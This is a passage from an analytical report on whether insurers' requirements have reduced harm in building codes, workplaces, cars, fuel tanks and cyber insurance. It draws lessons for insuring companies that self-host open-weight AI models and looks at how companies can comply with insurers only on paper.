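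Czajkowski and Simmons tested whether the grades predict damage from hail in Missouri, where each locality chooses its own code. They used claims from 2008 to 2010 that came from ISO, whose data covered over 200,000 customers, and from the insurer Travelers. They allowed for the size of the hail, the number of storms, and the age and construction of the houses, among other things. Areas with good grades had 10 to 20% less damage. (A summary on ISO's website gives 12 to 28%.)

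Hail is an odd test of code enforcement, because building codes mainly address other dangers, such as wind and earthquakes, and generally don't require hail-resistant roofing. Czajkowski and Simmons argue that enforcement improves roofs anyway, for example by stopping builders from laying new shingles over old ones. Alternatively, towns with good building departments may also have residents who look after their roofs. The data included the age of the houses but not how well their owners maintained them.

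The evidence that codes work is stronger in Florida. Hurricane Andrew exposed decades of poor construction there in 1992, and the state later adopted one of the strictest codes in the country. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) estimates from ten years of insured losses that the code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72% and saved $6 for every $1 it added to building costs. The International Code Council, which writes model codes, says that good administration and enforcement reduce losses by a further 15 to 25%. But Florida's code is a state law that followed a disaster, and insurers' main contribution to these estimates was the claims data.

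The same problem affects a figure that supporters of insurance often quote. Trout and colleagues say that insurers give discounts for good grades because the grading schedules work, and they cite an estimate from the National Institute of Building Sciences that up-to-date building codes save $11 for every $1 they cost. That estimate covers the benefit of the codes, whatever led towns to adopt them. Insurers can take credit only for the savings in towns that adopted a code because of their insurance grade, and the institute did not measure how many did.

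### The FORTIFIED standard

The Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety, an insurer-funded research body, wrote a voluntary construction standard called FORTIFIED. Its basic level, Fortified Roof, requires stronger fastenings, a sealed roof deck and reinforced edges. The highest level, Gold, adds stronger doors, windows and walls, and ties the roof to the walls and the walls to the foundation. A trained evaluator inspects each house, and the institute checks the evaluator's evidence before it gives the house a designation.

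Hurricane Sally, which struck Alabama in September 2020, was the first hurricane to hit a large number of these houses. The state's insurance regulator ordered insurers to hand over their records for the coastal area, and 86 companies supplied data. In *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (2025), the regulator and the Center for Risk and Insurance Research use these records to compare each FORTIFIED house with the nearest conventional house, no more than a quarter of a mile away, so that both faced almost the same wind and rain. They leave out claims for damage from fallen trees, which the standard isn't designed to prevent.

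| Level | Houses of each type | Claims, conventional | Claims, FORTIFIED | Average loss per policy, conventional | Average loss per policy, FORTIFIED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 1,558 | 277 | 75 | $3,341 | $791 |
| Gold | 5,150 | 1,228 | 290 | $4,897 | $938 |

FORTIFIED houses had about three-quarters fewer claims. Some of the difference may come from roof age, which the researchers left to later reports. FORTIFIED roofs were at most about ten years old when Sally struck, while conventional roofs could have been much older. The regulator, the Alabama Department of Insurance, also runs the state program that promotes the standard, and the insurers' institute gave the study technical support.

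Several coastal towns had already put nearly identical requirements in their building codes, with municipal inspectors checking the work, so the researchers could compare private with public enforcement. Houses with a Fortified Roof designation did more than 50% better than houses under an equivalent town code. The researchers think private inspection is the likely reason, because evaluators verify every feature and town inspectors may not see them all. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that private checking adds something to a written rule, but it has weaknesses. The researchers identified the town-code houses by when they were built or re-roofed, so some may never have met the code. Owners who seek a designation may also be more careful. At the Gold level, the two groups did about equally well.

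Insurers' own prices explain little of the standard's spread in Alabama. State law has required insurers to give discounts since 2009, and these now range from 20% to 50% of the wind portion of the premium. Yet *Resilience in Alabama* (Powell 2025) counts only 333 designations by 2014. The state began paying grants of up to $10,000 per roof in 2016, and by 2024 there were 52,805 designations. Grants paid for about 8,700 of these houses, but they also gave contractors and evaluators a reason to learn the system. The new town codes helped as well, because a builder who must already meet an equivalent code pays little extra for a designation.

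The discount alone was not enough, as a rough calculation shows. The average retrofit in the grant program cost about $13,000, and the average conventional house in the Sally data had a premium of $2,135. Even if all of that premium were for wind, a 35% discount would save about $750 a year, and the owner would need 17 years to recover the cost. A $10,000 grant would cut that to four years. The extra cost is smaller for an owner who needs a new roof anyway. Many insurers also doubted the standard until a real hurricane had tested it, so in Alabama the state was pressing insurers at least as much as insurers were pressing homeowners.

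### Workplaces

Workers' compensation pays employees who are injured at work, whoever was at fault. Almost every US state requires employers to have it. Under experience rating, an employer's premium depends partly on its own past claims. In simplified form:

premium = industry premium × (1 + weight × (own claims ÷ expected claims − 1))

The weight given to an employer's own claims record is close to 1 for a very large employer, whose record is a good indicator of how safe it is, and close to 0 for a very small one, whose record is mostly luck. If a large firm with a weight of 0.8 and a small firm with a weight of 0.1 both have claims 30% below their industry's norm, the large firm gets a 24% discount and the small firm gets 3%. Experience rating therefore gives small firms little reason to become safer, even if the insurer calculates the discounts correctly.

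The best-known estimate of the effect on deaths comes from *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (Moore and Viscusi, 1989). It combined a 1982 survey of American households with new federal data on deaths at work to see how death rates varied with the benefits that injured workers could claim. Higher benefits could make workers less careful, but they also make accidents more expensive for employers whose premiums depend on their claims. Moore and Viscusi found that the effect on employers outweighed any carelessness, and estimated that death rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation. About 4,500 people a year die at work, according to a report by the federal workplace safety agency OSHA, republished by the Teamsters union (Teamsters, 2021). If the 1982 relationship still held, workers' compensation would be saving roughly 900 lives a year.

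Deaths are a good measure because employers can hardly hide them. The comparison with having no workers' compensation is the weak point, because Moore and Viscusi could not observe a state without it. They extrapolated from differences between more and less generous benefits. More generous benefits may go along with other differences, such as stronger unions.

States replaced lawsuits with workers' compensation at different times in the early twentieth century, so historians can study the effects of the switch. James Chelius found in the 1970s that deaths from machinery fell afterward, but Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines rose. Fishback's explanation was that miners now had less to lose from an accident, and that mine owners, who now paid for every accident, could not easily make them more careful. Miners worked in separate underground rooms where supervisors rarely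 saw them.

Workplaces have also become safer for reasons unrelated to insurance. Leeth (2012), in *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, attributes the long decline in injuries less to OSHA than to the movement of workers into safer industries, better safety technology and employers' financial incentives, of which workers' compensation is only one.

Estimates for non-fatal injuries are harder to interpret. John Ruser found in 1985 that higher benefits were associated with more reported injuries, but the increase was smaller in large firms, whose premiums follow their claims more closely. Large firms may have prevented more injuries, or they may have been better at keeping injuries from being reported.

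There is good reason to suspect the second explanation in some cases. An employer can reduce its claims by fixing a dangerous machine, but also by disputing claims, discouraging workers from reporting them, or persuading a doctor to treat an injury as minor. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that some employers avoided recording injuries for fear of higher workers' compensation costs or of losing contracts. Over a third of the health practitioners it surveyed who treat workers said they had been pressured to provide less treatment than an injury needed, to avoid having to record it.

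### Cars

Car insurance can make driving more dangerous. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared US states from 1970 to 1998, when many made insurance compulsory, and found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured. They also estimated that no-fault laws, under which injured drivers claim mainly from their own insurer, raised deaths by about 6%. Trout cites their work as strong evidence of moral hazard, but notes that the wider research on no-fault laws has not found conclusive evidence of more accidents.

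Drivers became safer under electronic tracking, but they had volunteered for it, and reckless drivers may never sign up if insurers make it optional.

Car insurers have probably had more influence through research than through premiums. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars into barriers and publishes a rating for each model. According to Trout, insurers were running such tests long before the federal road safety agency did. In 2011, the institute's researchers studied real accidents in which cars were struck on the driver's side. Drivers of the best-rated models were about 70% less likely to die than drivers of the worst-rated, after allowing for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight.

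That result shows that the test measures something real, but not how many of the safer cars exist because of the ratings. The federal government publishes its own crash ratings and requires seat belts, airbags and electronic stability control. Carmakers also design for foreign markets that have their own tests. Some improvement would have happened anyway, and no study has isolated the insurers' share.

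Automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver fails to react, raises the same difficulty. Trout and colleagues credit the institute with pushing carmakers to adopt it. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised the institute and the federal agency that they would fit it to nearly all new cars by 2022, and the agency issued a binding rule in 2024. The institute's researchers found that the technology roughly halves crashes in which a car hits the one in front. The agreement probably made it standard on cheap cars sooner, but it was already spreading among expensive ones, and the government was a party to the deal.

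The ratings work without underwriting, because buyers and journalists read them and carmakers dislike bad publicity. An insurers' institute could likewise publish ratings of AI models without insuring any company that uses them.

### Underground fuel tanks

One of the clearest measurements of the effect of risk-based premiums comes from underground fuel tanks at petrol stations. US law requires tank owners to show that they can pay for the damage if a tank leaks. Many states set up public funds to help small stations comply, and these generally charged every station the same. Private insurers charge according to visible risk factors, such as the tank's age and type.

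Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) used 14 years of records from individual gas stations to study what happened when a state closed its fund and owners had to buy private cover. The frequency of leaks fell by more than 20%. Some of the fall may have come from owners closing old tanks rather than repairing them, which also prevents leaks.

The stations were insured both before and after, so the study compares risk-based prices with flat ones and doesn't show that insurance works better than having none. Trout reports that in other research on pollution insurance, cover appears to make firms more careful about rare disasters such as oil spills, but sometimes less careful about small, frequent pollution.

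The tanks are relevant to AI because petrol stations are the kind of small account that insurers rarely inspect closely. Close inspection was unnecessary because a few facts about a tank predicted much of the risk.

### Which of these conditions hold for open-weight models

Where precautions clearly reduced harm, somebody could see the hazard, the technology changed slowly, losses were frequent enough to study, insurers or a regulator pooled the records, and a law backed the private rule. This list comes from a handful of cases, and frequent losses and pooled records may be on it partly because researchers need such data to measure a success. In the coal mines, deaths were frequent and a law made owners pay, but the owners could not see what the miners were doing, and deaths rose. Visibility may therefore matter more than the other conditions.

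No study has tested any of this on companies that run open-weight models, so what follows is inference.

Insurers can check some hazards directly, as when an evaluator photographs the nails in a roof. The nearest equivalents for a self-hosted model are its name and version, the data it can read and the actions it can take without approval. An underwriter can ask about all of these at little cost, as with the age of a fuel tank, though nobody yet knows how well they predict losses. Insurers can also test downloaded weights without the developer's permission, much as the highway safety institute can test a car it buys from a dealer. But unlike most drivers, who don't rebuild their cars, a company may fine-tune its model in private. The insurer can then see little of the hazard, just as the mine owner could see little of what the miners did.

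**Stable technology.** The circuit breaker that detects sparking wires took four years to go from UL's first investigation to a requirement in the electrical code. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that pace it would double twelve times in four years, so a standard that took that long to adopt would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. Standards for downloaded weights would be slightly easier to keep current because the weights don't change on their own, but the ways people attack or misuse them do change.

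**Frequent losses.** ISO's Missouri data contained 12,329 hail claims in three years from about a fifth of the state's insurance market. AI has produced few claims of any kind so far, and no public count separates those that involve open-weight models. Trout's view that insurers have the most room to help where accidents are rare can be consistent with a need for many claims, as the fuel tanks suggest. A leak is rare for any one station, so the owner learns little from experience, but an insurer with thousands of stations sees leaks every year. AI insurers don't yet have enough customers to see losses that regularly.

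Insurers have shared property claims through ISO for decades, yet the Alabama study needed an order from the regulator. AI insurers have no comparable shared database, although Trout and colleagues recommend building one. For open-weight models, each entry would have to record the exact model version and whether the company had modified it. Otherwise, insurers could not tell a fault in the original weights from a mistake by one company's programmer.

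Private insurers added prices, inspections or data to legal obligations that people could not easily avoid. States require workers' compensation, fuel tank owners must show they can pay for leaks, towns enforce building codes, and Alabama requires insurers to give discounts for FORTIFIED roofs. Neither the United States nor the EU, even under its new product liability rules, has a general law requiring companies to insure the AI they use. A small firm that dislikes an insurer's questions about its downloaded model can therefore go without the policy and keep running the model.

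## Has cyber insurance made companies more secure?

Cyber insurance covers the costs of data breaches, hacking and similar incidents. It lacks most of the conditions that helped insurers prevent fires and fuel leaks. The threat changes constantly, companies hide many incidents, insurers struggle to see how well a client protects itself, and no general law requires companies to buy coverage. AI insurance has the same problems, so cyber insurance is its nearest precedent.

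### From easy cover to the ransomware losses

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, trace the cyber insurance market to a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. Customers could then sue, and companies bought insurance to cover the legal bills. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to make the market grow. The department hoped insurers would learn from their claims which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them.

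Few insurers made companies more secure while the cyber insurance market was growing fast. Between 2014 and 2020, underwriters often had to quote a price knowing only the company's name, with no application form, according to an industry specialist in Actuarial Review's *Cyber Challenges*. US cyber premiums grew by an average of 20% a year in the four years to 2020, and claims by 39%, according to figures from the ratings agency AM Best in Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Totally Reassess Approach to ‘Grim’ Cyber Insurance Market* (2021).

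Criminals then turned to ransomware, software that locks a company's files until the company pays. The average payment on a settled claim under a standalone cyber policy rose from $145,000 in 2019 to $359,000 in 2020, according to Fitch figures in Carrier Management (2021). The average loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) of the 20 largest US cyber insurers rose from 44.8% to 67.8%, according to Insurance Insider's *AM Best*. The worst 5% of insurers had loss ratios of about 138% or more.

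Trout blames the pandemic, which hardly anyone foresaw. Staff suddenly worked from home on poorly secured connections, and criminals exploited their anxiety. That explains part of the jump in loss ratios, but they were already rising. Trout puts the industry's ratio for 2017 at 32.4%, about 12 points below the 2019 ratio for the largest insurers. Seven months later, Trout and colleagues put more of the blame on insurers. They argue that underwriters competing for customers lacked the leverage to demand basic precautions, which might have blunted the surge.

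Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. They also began to insist on particular precautions:

- multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, as well as a password;
- endpoint monitoring, software on each computer that looks for signs of an attack;
- backups that allow a company to restore its files without paying a ransom.

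Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' unease in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. That date looks too early, since many insurers were still selling cover without asking questions. Most of the pressure to adopt it came after the ransomware losses, when companies had few other insurers to turn to.

### Have insurers become lenient again?

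US cyber insurance prices fell for 13 quarters in a row before levelling off, according to Rosanes (2026), in *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*. The ratings agency S&P expects they could rise in the second half of 2027, while the European market is still weakening. Loss ratios are also rising, which Hemenway (2026), in *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium*, attributes partly to claims by third parties, such as customers who sue after a breach. Snape (2026), in *Cyber rates keep falling*, found in September that buyers had to work harder for each further price cut, a sign that the soft market may be near its end.

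It is harder to tell whether insurers have also relaxed their security requirements. Analysts track prices every quarter, but there seems to be no similar public count of applicants that insurers reject for lacking multi-factor authentication. Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in 2025 that many insurers still relied on questionnaires because more accurate checks might annoy clients, who could go to a competitor. The pressure to keep clients happy is strongest when cover is cheap.

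A full return to the habits of the 2010s seems unlikely, though. Insurers now use software that scans an applicant's internet-facing systems in minutes, with no effort from the applicant. Brokers also do more of the checking before an application reaches an insurer, as the broker Christopher Keegan describes in Davis (2026), *Cyber insurance holds steady as AI sharpens attack sophistication*.

Some insurers have become stricter about what they pay for. Snape (2026) warns in *Cyber’s soft market is masking a coverage squeeze* that low prices may hide exclusions and sublimits (lower caps on particular losses) for businesses that depend on outside technology. These terms protect the insurer's finances without making the customer safer.

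### Three ways to halve a loss ratio

Much of the evidence that cyber insurance works consists of loss ratios. An insurer can lower its loss ratio by making its clients more secure, but also by charging more or by dropping the clients most likely to suffer an attack.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies for $20,000 a year each. Half are well run, each with a 2% chance of a serious attack each year, and half are badly run, each with a 6% chance. The insurer can expect four attacks a year. If each costs it $350,000, it pays out $1.4 million on premiums of $2 million, a loss ratio of 70%. The table shows what happens if the insurer doubles its prices, drops the badly run companies, or gets all 100 companies to adopt a control that halves their risk.

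| What the insurer does | Premiums | Claims | Loss ratio | Attacks on the 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2 million | $1.4 million | 70% | 4 |
| Doubles its prices | $4 million | $1.4 million | 35% | 4 |
| Drops the badly run half | $1 million | $350,000 | 35% | 4 |
| Halves every client's risk | $2 million | $700,000 | 35% | 2 |

The insurer's accounts look equally good in the last three rows, but only the change in the last row prevents any attacks. Dropping high-risk companies could help indirectly if some of them improve their security to get cover again.

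### The gap between the best and worst insurers

Trout and colleagues used regulators' data from 2018 to 2024 to compare the loss ratios of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. The gap between the best and worst quartiles was 53 points in 2019 and 74 points in 2020, when ransomware claims surged, and it narrowed later as premiums rose. Trout and colleagues conclude that disciplined underwriting and help with security lead to fewer and smaller claims. They accept that scholars are generally sceptical about this, but argue that accurate pricing alone cannot explain such large differences.

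The widening in 2020 is weaker evidence than it looks. The average loss ratio rose by about half that year, from 44.8% to 67.8%. If claims had risen by the same proportion at every insurer and prices had stayed the same, the gap between insurers would also have grown by half, from 53 points to 80. It grew only to 74, so the best insurers did not pull further ahead than they would have with a uniform rise in claims.

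Trout and colleagues' quartiles also exaggerate the difference in skill. Each contains only five insurers, ranked by how low their claims were. Even if all twenty insurers were equally competent, the best and worst quartiles would differ every year, because a few large claims can ruin one insurer's results and leave another's unaffected.

But luck probably doesn't explain everything. Trout and colleagues note that specialists such as Corvus and Beazley, which help their customers with security, report low loss ratios too. In 2020 the insurer Zurich had a loss ratio of 46.7%, fourth best among the largest writers, and one of its managers told S&P Global that working with security companies was the reason.

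Those insurers may simply choose their customers well. InsuranceNewsNet's *Performance gap between cyber underwriters will widen in 2022* reports that the chief executive of CyberCube, which sells risk analysis to insurers, expected the gap to widen because some insurers had adopted stricter underwriting standards. Trout and colleagues also cite an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that better risk selection could cut cyber insurers' loss ratios by 16%. Selection and pricing probably explain more of the gap than improved security does. A better test would follow the same companies before and after they bought cover, and compare them with similar companies that bought none.

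### The German comparison

According to Trout and colleagues, a survey of German businesses found that insured companies' cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy grew by 250%. If insured companies' losses had grown at the economy-wide rate, they would now be about twice as high.

However, the figures come from Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), which compares insurance industry figures for policyholders with an estimate of the economic impact of cybercrime in Germany, rather than taking both from a single survey. It does not name the estimate's source. Allianz, which sells cyber insurance, credits insured companies' awareness of the risk, the precautions insurers require, and insurers' advice and help during attacks.

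The two numbers probably measure different things. The German trade association Bitkom polled 1,002 companies and estimated €289.2 billion in damage, as teiss' *Cyber attacks cost German economy 300 billion euros in past year* reports. That total includes theft, lost production and legal costs, and the German financial regulator's *Cyber insurance* (2024) says Bitkom's estimates also cover espionage and sabotage. Cyber policies generally don't pay for the lost value of stolen trade secrets. Insurers can also lower their own figures by raising deductibles or reducing limits.

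Selection matters here too. ZEW's *Companies Insure Against Cyberattacks* found that almost half of about 1,200 German companies surveyed had cyber insurance, and that larger companies were more likely to have it. Large companies can afford security staff whether or not they are insured. Insurers may also have turned away the companies with the worst security, whose losses would then count only in the economy-wide figure.

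Allianz does not specify whether the 70% is growth in total losses or in the average loss per company. If it is growth in total losses, and the number of policyholders also grew, losses per company grew more slowly, which would make the insurers' record look better. For example, if the number of policyholders had doubled, the average loss per company would have fallen by 15%.

Even if insured companies became more secure, other companies could benefit less. Trout notes that when one company hardens its security, others can become more attractive targets. Some of the growth in uninsured companies' losses could therefore come from attacks that insured companies deflected.

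### Evidence on particular controls

Studies of individual security controls would be more useful than comparisons of insurers, but little independent evidence of this kind is public, so the main source is insurers' own claims analyses. Allianz reports that in the first half of 2025 the average severity of its cyber claims fell by more than 50%, and the frequency of claims above €1 million fell by about 30%. It attributes the declines to large companies' spending on security, detection and response. It also says that detecting and containing an attack early can cut the cost of a claim by a factor of 1,000. That figure presumably compares an intrusion stopped within hours with one that shuts down the whole company, so it does not measure the average effect of buying monitoring software.

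These figures show that fast responses limit damage, but they do not show how much of the spending insurers caused. A company that pays for round-the-clock monitoring probably also installs updates promptly and trains its staff, so a simple comparison of claims overstates the effect of monitoring.

Attackers also change their methods. Allianz finds that 40% of large claims in the first half of 2025 involved stolen data, up from 25% in 2024. Criminals who lock a company's files increasingly also copy them and threaten to publish them. Backups let a company restore locked files but don't stop criminals from publishing stolen ones.

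Multi-factor authentication is the best evidence insurers have that they made companies more secure. It makes a stolen password much less useful, and insurers demanded it from many companies at once, when those companies had little choice. But New York's financial regulator has also required it for outside access to banks' and insurers' networks since 2018, and large software companies began to switch it on by default. Insurers probably sped up its adoption, especially among companies that no regulator required to use it, but nobody has measured by how much.

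### The dispute between Schwarcz and Wolff and Trout

Daniel Schwarcz, one of the two law professors who earlier challenged the claim that insurers regulate, and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar, argue that insurance has done little to make computer systems safer and will do little to make AI safer. They give four reasons.

Insurers lacked data because few laws required companies to report incidents other than breaches of personal data. Attackers also changed their tactics, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones.

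Insurers also couldn't assess their clients' security, so most premiums depend on revenue or industry. Questionnaires miss details such as a forgotten account without multi-factor authentication.

Insurers also didn't know which precautions worked best. One reason is that the lawyers they send after an attack sometimes keep investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because they fear someone will use the findings in court. The security specialist Adam Shostack writes in *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that insurers have generally had little idea what leads to serious incidents and have repeatedly set the wrong prices as a result.

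Finally, one attack on a widely used product such as Windows could hit thousands of clients at once. Insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse with AI. An insurer may never learn that an attacker used AI, and people agree less about how to make AI safe than about how to secure a network. AI losses also fall under many kinds of policy, so fewer underwriters will specialize in them. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests, and they regret that the US did not pass a broad law on reporting cyber incidents until 2022, a decade after the Homeland Security meeting.

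*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, describes how cyber insurers have improved. Trout says they now scan clients' systems continuously, get security information from cloud companies, and agree on a few required controls. He also says that every new risk lacks data, and that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was because red teaming a live system is cheap. He finished the research before he joined AIUC.

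Trout also defends crude pricing. A premium based only on a company's size and industry doesn't reward careful companies, but companies still pay more for doing more of something risky. He notes that cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that size and industry predict total losses well enough.

Several of these points hold up better than others:

- **Required controls.** Trout is right that an insurer doesn't need precise prices to demand multi-factor authentication. Schwarcz and Wolff's claim that insurance has done little is therefore too strong if it covers the period since 2021. But profitable insurers and agreed requirements do not prove that companies suffer less harm.

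- **Pricing.** Schwarcz and Wolff's point survives for individual companies. Trout himself says that good total loss ratios reveal little about how accurately insurers price each policyholder. His defence of crude prices also works less well for AI than he suggests, because revenue is a poor measure of AI use. A company can run ten times as many AI agents this year on the same revenue, and its premium would stay the same. Trout and colleagues recommend pricing by usage for this reason.

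- **Data.** Tests can partly replace claims data, as Trout says. But a test can show how often a system gives a bad answer without showing how often a bad answer leads to a lawsuit, or what the lawsuit costs.

- **Lawyers.** Both sides agree that insurers sometimes reduce liability at the expense of safety, and that disclosure laws would help. Trout adds that clearer liability would too, and cites workers' compensation, after which American injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery and other changes contributed to that fall as well.

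Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers. Their strongest argument for a public role is that a government can force companies to report incidents, which insurers failed to get them to do for two decades.

Insurers have only a small stake in preventing losses, which neither side discusses. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach, and that cyber insurers pass half of their premiums to reinsurers. If reinsurers also bear half of the claims, an insurer saves about 14 cents for every dollar of loss it prevents, which gives it little reason to spend much on a client's security. Moral hazard also seems modest, because the company still bears 72% of the loss. So cyber insurance may have had only a small effect on security in either direction.

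In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham are optimistic about AI insurance because they expect it to start small and become a large business, as cyber insurance did. They may be right. But the cyber market grew quickly for years while many insurers asked almost nothing of their clients on security, so a large AI insurance market would not by itself make AI safer.

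### Cover for ransom payments

Cyber insurance can also increase crime. Economists call this third-party moral hazard because the insurance changes the behavior of someone other than the policyholder. Kidnap insurance is the classic example, since kidnappers can expect a larger ransom if the victim's family or employer is insured. Trout cites anecdotal evidence that bans on such insurance may have reduced kidnapping.

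Criminals who lock the files of an uninsured company with $600,000 in assets gain nothing by demanding $2 million, because the company can't pay it. The demand becomes realistic if the company has a policy that covers ransoms up to $2 million. The criminals may find the policy among the stolen files and learn the limit.

Paying a ransom may save the insurer money. If a $1 million ransom ends a shutdown that would otherwise cost the insurer $3 million in repairs and lost income, paying saves it $2 million. But the ransom also funds further attacks and shows other criminals that insured companies pay. Most of the cost of those attacks falls on other companies and their insurers. An insurer that refused to pay would bear all of the extra cost but get only a small share of the benefit from fewer attacks.

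Insurers can also discourage attacks by requiring backups. A company with good backups has less need to pay a ransom, so the requirement may discourage criminals more than the cover encourages them. Kidnap insurers have worked hard to limit the problem in the markets where their product is legal. It is not known whether insurance encourages or discourages ransomware overall. Kyle Logue, who helped to develop the theory of insurers as regulators, and Adam Shniderman have proposed banning cover for most ransom payments and requiring insurers to cover the other costs of an attack.

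None of the favorable evidence accounts for the harm that insurers' ransom payments help criminals do to other companies. An insurer's loss ratio leaves out losses at companies it doesn't insure. In the German comparison, this harm would make insurance look better, because it would raise the losses of uninsured companies.

### What carries over to open-weight models

No published study of cyber claims separates companies that host their own AI models from the rest, so these lessons are inferences.

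Cyber insurers' methods work well for the part of a self-hosted model that resembles other software, which is the server and the programs that load the weights and pass on customers' questions. Insurers already scan for internet-facing servers with missing updates or no password, and the same scan could find a model server that answers requests from anyone. The insurer could tell the company to fix it the same day. If the company rents its computers, the cloud provider may be able to confirm how the company has configured them. A closed model gives the insurer less to scan, because the model's provider maintains the servers.

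Cyber insurers' experience with software supply chains also applies to open-weight models, though self-hosting changes the risk. Allianz reports that losses from failures at suppliers rose from 6% of the value of large cyber claims in 2024 to 15% in the first half of 2025. A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep working when a closed provider's service goes down, but it still depends on the software that runs the model, which thousands of other companies may share. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion. A flaw in a popular program for running open-weight models could cause similar trouble on a smaller scale. An insurer that kept a list of its clients' software versions could warn them all at once, as cyber insurers already do for other programs.

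The experience with multi-factor authentication suggests that requirements are likely to work if they are cheap, apply to almost every company, and can be checked by an insurer with a yes or no. For self-hosted models, checking that the downloaded file is genuine and putting a password on the server both come close to meeting these conditions. Limiting which systems the model can reach is slightly harder to check, but it is also a concrete setting.

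A scan can't detect harm that comes from the model's ordinary behavior. Scanning the heating-equipment shop's server could confirm that its software is up to date and that strangers can't get in, but it would not reveal that the shop's assistant tells people to leave paraffin heaters on overnight. An insurer could test the public chatbot with questions, but that takes far more work than a scan, and it can't test an assistant from outside if only the shop's staff can use it. Cyber insurers' recent progress came largely from checks that need no help from the client, but for this kind of harm an insurer still needs the shop's cooperation.

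Insurers' difficulties with adaptable criminals apply only partly to open-weight models. Attackers will try to trick open-weight assistants into revealing data, and they will change their methods as defences improve. But the bad advice about heaters is accidental, and cover for it doesn't attract criminals as ransom cover can. Such accidents should be easier to predict from past claims, if the model stays the same long enough for insurers to collect them. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that even then insurers had not built the means to verify what their clients told them.

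## Would insurers' requirements produce real safeguards or paperwork?

A company can sometimes satisfy its insurer without becoming any safer. Shallow compliance means meeting a requirement on paper without reducing the risk it addresses. Imagine that the heating-equipment shop's insurer wants a person to review whatever the shop's AI assistant tells customers about safety. The shop could comply shallowly in several ways:

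- A false answer. The shop ticks "yes" on the form, although nobody reviews anything.

- A true answer about an ineffective control. An employee does review the answers, but approves two hundred a day at a glance.

- A control present only on audit day. A heating engineer reviews the answers during the week of the audit, then goes back to the warehouse.

- A control that lowers legal exposure without lowering harm. The shop adds a notice that the assistant may be wrong. This may help it in court, but customers will still leave paraffin heaters on overnight.

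An insurer can detect a false answer about a safeguard with one inspection. It has to measure results to find out whether a control works, and return unannounced to find out whether the control is used only during audits. It may not want to challenge a notice that provides only legal protection, because a notice that defeats lawsuits saves the insurer money too.

No published study examines how companies comply with insurers' AI requirements, for open-weight or closed models. The evidence comes from cyber insurance.

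### Answers that nobody checks

Cyber insurers have relied heavily on what applicants say about themselves. Of the nine British underwriters interviewed for *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019), eight used forms that applicants filled in, seven phoned the applicant, three used external audits, and only one used on-site audits. The sample is small, and the interviews predate the ransomware losses that made insurers stricter. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) finds that forms matter most for smaller organizations. One specialist interviewed for it thought insurers would do better to learn how well a company's controls worked against the risks it faced.

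A researcher could measure the error rate by comparing a sample of applicants' answers with their actual systems, but no such study seems to be public.

Shauhin Talesh's *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025), the fullest account of what insurers do with the answers, found that they rarely check those of a small or medium-sized company until it makes a claim. Talesh, a professor of law and sociology, studied American cyber insurance between 2016 and 2022. He interviewed 70 people in the business, including underwriters, brokers and lawyers, attended eight industry conferences, and read 60 application forms and 26 policies.

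One security chief described an employee who had answered "yes" to questions about the company's security plans without knowing whether that was true, because "yes" seemed to be the expected answer. At the next renewal the company changed those answers to "no". The insurer renewed the policy at a lower premium and never asked why the answers had changed. This is one anecdote from 2019, when insurers were competing hard for customers, but it shows that a company could admit weaknesses without paying more.

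The best-known dispute over a wrong answer involved International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer with 150 employees. The insurer Travelers sold ICS a $1 million cyber policy in April 2022, and criminals attacked the company with ransomware in May. In July Travelers sued to cancel the policy, arguing that it would not have sold the cover had it known that ICS was not using multi-factor authentication as the company had said, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). Reed Smith (2022) notes that the attack was apparently the company's second in two years.

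ICS did have multi-factor authentication, but Travelers said it protected only the firewall, not the server or the company's other systems, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. Whoever filled in the form may have lied, or may have answered with only the firewall in mind. No court decided which, because the two sides agreed in August to cancel the policy. A form about AI could lead to the same mistake. If it asks whether the company tests its AI system, a shop that tested its assistant once, before changing the model, could answer "yes" in good faith.

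Such mistakes seem to be common. The law firm Bird & Bird writes that when experts investigate an attack, insurers are finding that multi-factor authentication did not cover every application.

### Services that clients don't use

Many cyber insurers also offer help before an attack, such as staff training, scans, password tools and a few hours with a security consultant. Talesh's interviewees estimated that fewer than 10% of clients use these services. Some clients did not trust the insurer, and one risk manager feared that it would use the consultants' findings to fight a later claim. Others thought the services were poor. A security expert explained that a $20,000 premium cannot pay for $120,000 worth of protection, and that smaller premiums leave even less to spend on it.

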